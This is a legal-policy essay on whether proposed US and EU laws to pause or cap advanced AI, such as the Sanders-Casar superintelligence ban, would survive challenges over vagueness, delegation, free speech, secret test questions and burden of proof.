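The US Constitution's guarantee of due process rules out criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid, or that officials can enforce them as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how someone would typically commit the crime, then guess how risky that version was. The Court had already tried four times to settle what the phrase meant. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), it struck down a similar phrase in immigration law, where the penalty was deportation.

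Juries may apply loose terms such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague when nobody can tell what the decisive fact is, not merely when that fact is hard to prove.

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban AI that, in its sponsors' words, "exceeds" human performance across most domains. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes nearly the same definition in the bill's text. An existing model's performance is a real fact, unlike the imaginary crimes in *Johnson*. But the definition doesn't identify which humans or which domains, so two honest experts could agree on every score a model received and still disagree about whether it was illegal, which is the kind of uncertainty *Williams* describes.

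The bill's separate ban on precursors is probably easier to attack. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Deciding what a present-day model could lead to requires imagining future events, much as judges had to imagine crimes in *Johnson*. A court might resolve this vagueness by treating the list as complete. The first item is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The article points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research, so by their account the ban would cover models that companies already have. This is an objection to the bill's breadth, since Congress may ban existing products if it does so clearly.

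The word "greatly" is less clear. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research. Lawyers could argue at length about whether a doubling meets that standard. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, a term that appears once in the current bill without a definition. The new bill could avoid the argument by specifying a measurement, such as whether a model more than halves the time a fixed team needs for a fixed set of research projects.

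The penalty also affects how clear a law must be. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court allowed economic regulations to be less precise because businesses can study the rules and ask officials what they mean. It upheld a town's licensing ordinance, which carried a maximum fine of $500, for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court also said that punishing only knowing violations can make up for some vagueness. AI companies have the resources to ask officials for guidance. But under the Sanders-Casar bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and recklessness is enough to convict them. A reckless person consciously ignores a substantial risk, and it is hard to say when an engineer has ignored the risk that her model "exceeds" people if the bill doesn't specify which people.

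*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, compares the bill's proposed sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. However, American nuclear law defines the materials it controls by element and isotope, so laboratory tests can settle most disputes about what material a defendant had.

If Congress made it a crime to deploy a model that scores above 60% on a named edition of a test, run by an accredited laboratory under published conditions, a vagueness challenge would almost certainly fail. A law against training such a model would be harder to apply, because a developer learns the final score only after training. Drafters could solve this by punishing acts that a developer can recognise at the time, such as skipping a scheduled test or continuing to train for more than a day after the model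 scores above 60%.

### What Congress may leave to an agency

A test named in a statute would soon go out of date, so Congress would probably want an agency to choose and replace it. The nondelegation doctrine allows this if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal law for lacking one in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a telephone and internet subsidy funded by charges whose size the FCC sets. The majority found that Congress had made clear its general policy and the limits of the FCC's power, and it refused to require a numerical cap.

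An AI statute could direct an agency to set capability limits "at the level needed to prevent a substantial increase in the risk of mass-casualty attacks". That instruction is at least as definite as the clean-air law the Supreme Court upheld in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), which required standards "requisite to protect the public health".

Criminal penalties might require Congress to give an agency more guidance. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court considered a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Anyone who made the banned drug could go to prison. The Court did not decide whether criminal laws need more specific guidance, because this law gave enough either way. It required the Attorney General to consider specified factors, such as the pattern of abuse, and to give 30 days' notice. Congress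 could copy this arrangement for AI, so that an agency could add a newly discovered dangerous ability to the list within about a month.

The major questions doctrine is a greater obstacle for an administration that wants to act without a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. A president who tried to pause AI under an old law on exports or defence production would probably lose in court. A statute that expressly created the pause would supply the authorisation, but the doctrine might still apply if the new department used its yearly adjustment to cut the 10²⁵ threshold a thousandfold. That would bring universities under a law that Congress had aimed at a few companies. Congress could prevent a challenge on that ground by stating how far the department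 may move the threshold.

### Whose reading counts

From 1984 until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion to define a term, in which case the court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly. Courts also still review technical findings leniently. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court said judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

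If a model's score were near the limit and the result were disputed, a judge would decide whether "exceeds" includes a tie, but would normally accept the agency's finding that the model scored 62%. If Congress had told the agency to choose the test, the judge would also accept a reasonable choice, provided the agency had answered serious objections, such as evidence that a quarter of the questions were faulty. A bill that says only "exceeds human performance" would leave the judge much more to decide.

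Compute thresholds need interpretation too. Ball and Ramakrishnan list details that a statute would have to specify, including whether to count failed work that a developer repeats, computing used to generate synthetic data, and learning that continues after release. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations, loses the last 3 × 10²⁴ to a fault and repeats them. It has performed 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, but only 8 × 10²⁴ contributed to the finished model. If the statute specified only "10²⁵ operations in training", a judge would have to decide whether it covered the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that states might decide differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

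*Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) allows courts some deference to an agency's reading of its own regulation, but only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's expertise and considered judgement. Such a dispute might arise over the novice biology trial, where the verdict could depend on the formula for the confidence interval. If the agency had not named its formula, it would have to convince a court that it had not picked one to get the verdict it wanted.

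### Private tests and secret questions

Private groups such as METR and Epoch AI write many of the leading tests. An agency can give such a test legal force by incorporating it by reference, as American regulators have done with thousands of engineering standards. Federal rules limit each incorporation to one identified edition, so a later revision has no legal effect until the agency adopts it. This limit would have protected developers from METR's January 2026 revision, but also kept the older tasks in law until the agency finished a new rule.

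Congress may not hand the decision to a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court confirmed that a private body may advise and calculate as long as a public agency makes the final decision. This limit matters for the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "independent verification organization" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the act would define. Organisations that measured models against a level set in law would be legally safe, but they could expect a challenge if they chose the level themselves.

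People must also be able to read the law that binds them, so material incorporated into it must be reasonably available to those it affects. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that a nonprofit could post incorporated standards online for free. Publishing an AI test in full would ruin it, though publication does no harm to a standard for steel pipes. A regulator could publish the method, the pass mark and some sample questions but keep the live questions secret, as bar examiners do.

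A developer that failed a test would want to see the questions, and might have good reason to, because a score alone would not reveal faulty questions like those in SWE-bench Verified. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts deciding what due process requires weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government. In 2017, a federal judge in Houston let teachers pursue a due process claim against a school district that rated them with a company's secret formula, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores.

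In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to make an employer give its aptitude tests directly to a union, since leaks could make the tests useless. One alternative was to show them to a psychologist chosen by the union. An AI regulator could similarly let the developer choose an expert with security clearance, who would read the questions and the model's answers and argue the appeal in a closed hearing. The regulator could then retire the disputed questions and publish them.

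### Code, research and free speech

Developers could also argue that a limit on AI is a limit on speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. Courts usually allow such a restriction if it serves an important purpose and burdens little more speech than necessary.

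A licence to train large models would have a good chance of being upheld under that approach, since training means running calculations in a data centre, and a limit on a model's ability to write attack software concerns a function. A developer would argue that a language model's function is to produce text, so forbidding a model because of what it can write is a prior restraint on speech. American judges are deeply suspicious of such restraints, though it remains unsettled how far the First Amendment protects a model's weights or output. The wording of the specification would therefore matter, because a limit on producing working exploits against a test server is easier to defend than a ban on systems that can "deceive humans", which sounds like a judgement about content.

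Bans on research are far more open to challenge on free-speech grounds. Scher includes review before publication among his measures for enforcing MIRI's treaty, and he thinks penalties could include prison. His informal estimate, which he calls speculative, is that criminalisation would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level. A government would welcome that reduction, but a court might see it as proof of how much speech the law suppressed. The best-known precedent gives such bans little support. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Capability specifications don't help here, because they can be tested on a system but not on a paper. Lawmakers would do better to restrict large experiments rather than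 publication.

### Proof and appeals

To convict a developer of exceeding a capability ceiling, the government would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model exceeded it. A licensing law can instead put the burden of proof on the applicant. American drug companies have to supply substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug works, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a drug if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe. Congress could treat AI systems the same way, if the law survived a free-speech challenge. A developer would then be denied a license whenever nobody could establish what its model was unable to do.

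The legal standard of proof is separate from the statistical confidence level that a specification requires. *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) established that the ordinary standard in formal federal agency hearings is "more likely than not". Under the pathogen specification, a developer would have to show that a proper trial more likely than not produced a 95% upper limit below 5 percentage points. If the rule omitted the 95%, a developer could argue that it only had to show a 51% chance that its model was safe. Drafters should therefore put the confidence level in the rule.

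Exceptions to a pause would complicate prosecutions, because a company could claim that it had permission. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned doctors accused of illegally prescribing opioids. The Court held that once a doctor produced evidence of authorisation, prosecutors had to prove that he knew he was acting without authorisation. That statute punished only knowing or intentional conduct. Under a statute that also punished recklessness, prosecutors might only have to show that executives ignored an obvious risk that their permission had lapsed, for example after engineers gave an approved model new tools. It would be much easier to judge whether a company still had permission if that permission were tied to one weights file and one harness.

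A developer refused a licence could ask a federal court to review the decision. The court would use the agency's record to check whether the agency had followed its own rules and explained its decision. If it had not, the court would normally send the case back to the agency instead of granting the licence. A developer could therefore win after a year and a half and still have no licence for a model that had become obsolete.

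*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) shows how little an applicant can rely on a vague standard. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids had to show that their products were "appropriate for the protection of the public health", but FDA guidance did not specify exactly what evidence they needed. The agency later refused applicants who lacked strong evidence that their flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. The companies argued that the FDA had changed its requirements without warning, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that argument because the agency had never committed itself to a lower standard. If an AI regulator published a specification, a developer could hold it to the stated threshold.

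Federal law normally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before it revokes a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. An exception that expires automatically when the developer retrains the model would avoid some of that delay, though the developer could still dispute whether a small change counted as retraining.

### European law

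The EU's treaties allow its legislature to delegate to the Commission only the power to supplement or amend "non-essential" parts of a law. In 2012, the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling sea borders because they involved political choices that the legislature had to make itself. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or add a benchmark, but it could hardly use a delegated act to turn that threshold into a ban on training, so a European pause would need new legislation.

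Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that the EU AI Act's wording already looked dated. It covers "models", although systems and agents built from them may become the greater source of risk. "Cumulative" training compute would also have to be read very broadly to include the computing that reasoning models do while they answer. He expected the 10²⁵ figure to matter more in practice than a presumption should, because Article 51 provides no other definite cutoff.

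Such a presumption may be hard to rebut, as a case under the Digital Markets Act suggests. That law presumes that a company above certain financial and user thresholds is a "gatekeeper" with extra duties. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China. In 2024, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's rejection of ByteDance's arguments because they did not cast enough doubt on the presumption. The AI Act words its test differently, so a developer might fare better, but a few low benchmark scores would probably not be enough.

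A company has two months to challenge a Commission decision and must obey it in the meantime, unless the court suspends it. On complex technical questions, EU judges look mainly for manifest errors, though they also check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the General Court (then the Court of First Instance) upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, ruling that officials could act without conclusive proof of danger if they had assessed the risk scientifically and it was more than hypothetical. A regulator could use the same reasoning to refuse an exception when its tests had not ruled out a dangerous ability. The courts review fines under the AI Act more closely, and can cancel, reduce or increase them.

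For technical detail, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which private bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 target for the first set under the AI Act, and the delay was a main reason the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. For general-purpose models, a code of practice published in July 2025 serves in place of standards. Developers who sign it define their own levels of risk, so it has the same weakness as the company frameworks.

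The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a case about crushed stone, that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private bodies write them. If such a standard contained an AI test, the Court could therefore give a single interpretation of it for the whole Union. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court ordered free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because of the public's interest in knowing the law. A harmonised AI standard could therefore hardly contain secret test questions, so drafters would have to put the method in the standard and let a public body keep the questions.

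### Fixed tests and flexible standards

American courts would be most comfortable with a fixed test, because it gives developers notice and judges something definite to enforce. But the test may be outdated within a year or two as models improve, and companies can design products to fall just below the limit, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip. A flexible standard such as "unreasonable risk" can cover abilities that nobody foresaw, and it gives companies no exact limit to design around. But an official can also use it to treat a critic's model as more dangerous than a political ally's, and the critic may never be able to prove the motive.

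Caputo thinks rules need specificity to mean anything, but that too much of it can become a trap as the technology and the economy change.

The choice between a precise test and a general standard should depend partly on how many applications the regulator expects to decide. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules cost more to write and general standards cost more to apply. Suppose a regulator spends $5 million to develop and audit a test that stays useful for 18 months. Deciding an application costs $50,000 with the test, or $500,000 in experts and hearings under a general standard. The test is cheaper overall if there are at least 12 applications in the 18 months, because it saves $450,000 on each, or $5.4 million in total. A regulator dealing with hundreds of protein and weather models would easily reach that number, while one supervising a handful of frontier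 models might not. The comparison leaves out the cost of wrong decisions, which could be far greater than the cost of either approach.

A law can also put a flexible requirement inside a fixed procedure. LegisLetter reports that testers under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have to use attacks that match or exceed real-world jailbreaking techniques. Congress would not have to amend this wording each time attackers improved, but a developer could dispute whether a particular round of testing met the requirement or was excessive.

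### Revision, expiry and safe harbours

A statute could require the agency to replace the test every year. But ordinary federal rulemaking often takes more than a year once the agency has answered public comments and defended the rule in court, so the test in force might always be one edition behind. Under a temporary power like the one in *Touby*, a new edition could take effect after 30 days and lapse unless the agency confirmed it through the full rulemaking procedure.

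An expiry date forces legislators to revisit the law, but drafters have to consider what happens if Congress deadlocks. If a ceiling expires, everything it prohibited becomes legal, whereas if the test for an exception to a pause expires, nobody new can qualify and the pause becomes stricter. Either could happen without Congress voting for it. The seven-year limit on the Hawley-Blumenthal programme would have a smaller effect, because only a testing requirement would lapse.

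Another remedy is a safe harbour, in which the law imposes a general duty, such as reasonable care, and protects any company that passes a fixed test. A company with an unusual product can skip the test and argue that it was careful. This arrangement is sensible for liability but risky as a way out of a pause, because companies would concentrate on the test, and an official pass would protect a dangerous model until the government withdrew the pass. Even then, the government could not punish companies for having relied on it. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters because the agency had changed its policy on indecency after the programmes aired.

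### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would set the threshold by company rather than by model. Their law would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passed a certain amount. Financial and insurance regulators already supervise firms in this way, partly because risky products in those industries change quickly. A company would know whether the law covered it before it trained anything, and auditors are used to checking accounts. The regulator could also examine things that model tests would not cover, such as how the company protects its algorithmic secrets and guards against sabotage by employees.

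Ball and Ramakrishnan support the idea with the history of California's SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of its next model. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a law might one day refer directly to dangerous abilities or tendencies, but they think it is too early because experts still disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them.

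Spending is also an imperfect proxy. A company could divide its research among affiliates, so the law would have to add their budgets together. Small groups would also fall below any threshold meant for the largest developers. At the rental price assumed earlier, the distilled model that took 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations would cost about $8 million, far below such a threshold.

The Sanders-Casar bill already includes a form of entity regulation. Stan reports that after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Tom's Guide adds that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. But the bill defines advanced AI by the 10²⁵ threshold, so its charter rule would have the problems of counting operations, which a spending threshold would avoid.

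An exception to a pause should depend on the particular system as well as on who built it, because a careful company can build a dangerous model and one of the largest developers might want to train a harmless weather model. Congress could use companies' spending to decide which of them must register, open their records and admit inspectors, and still require a test of the particular system before any of them resumed training.
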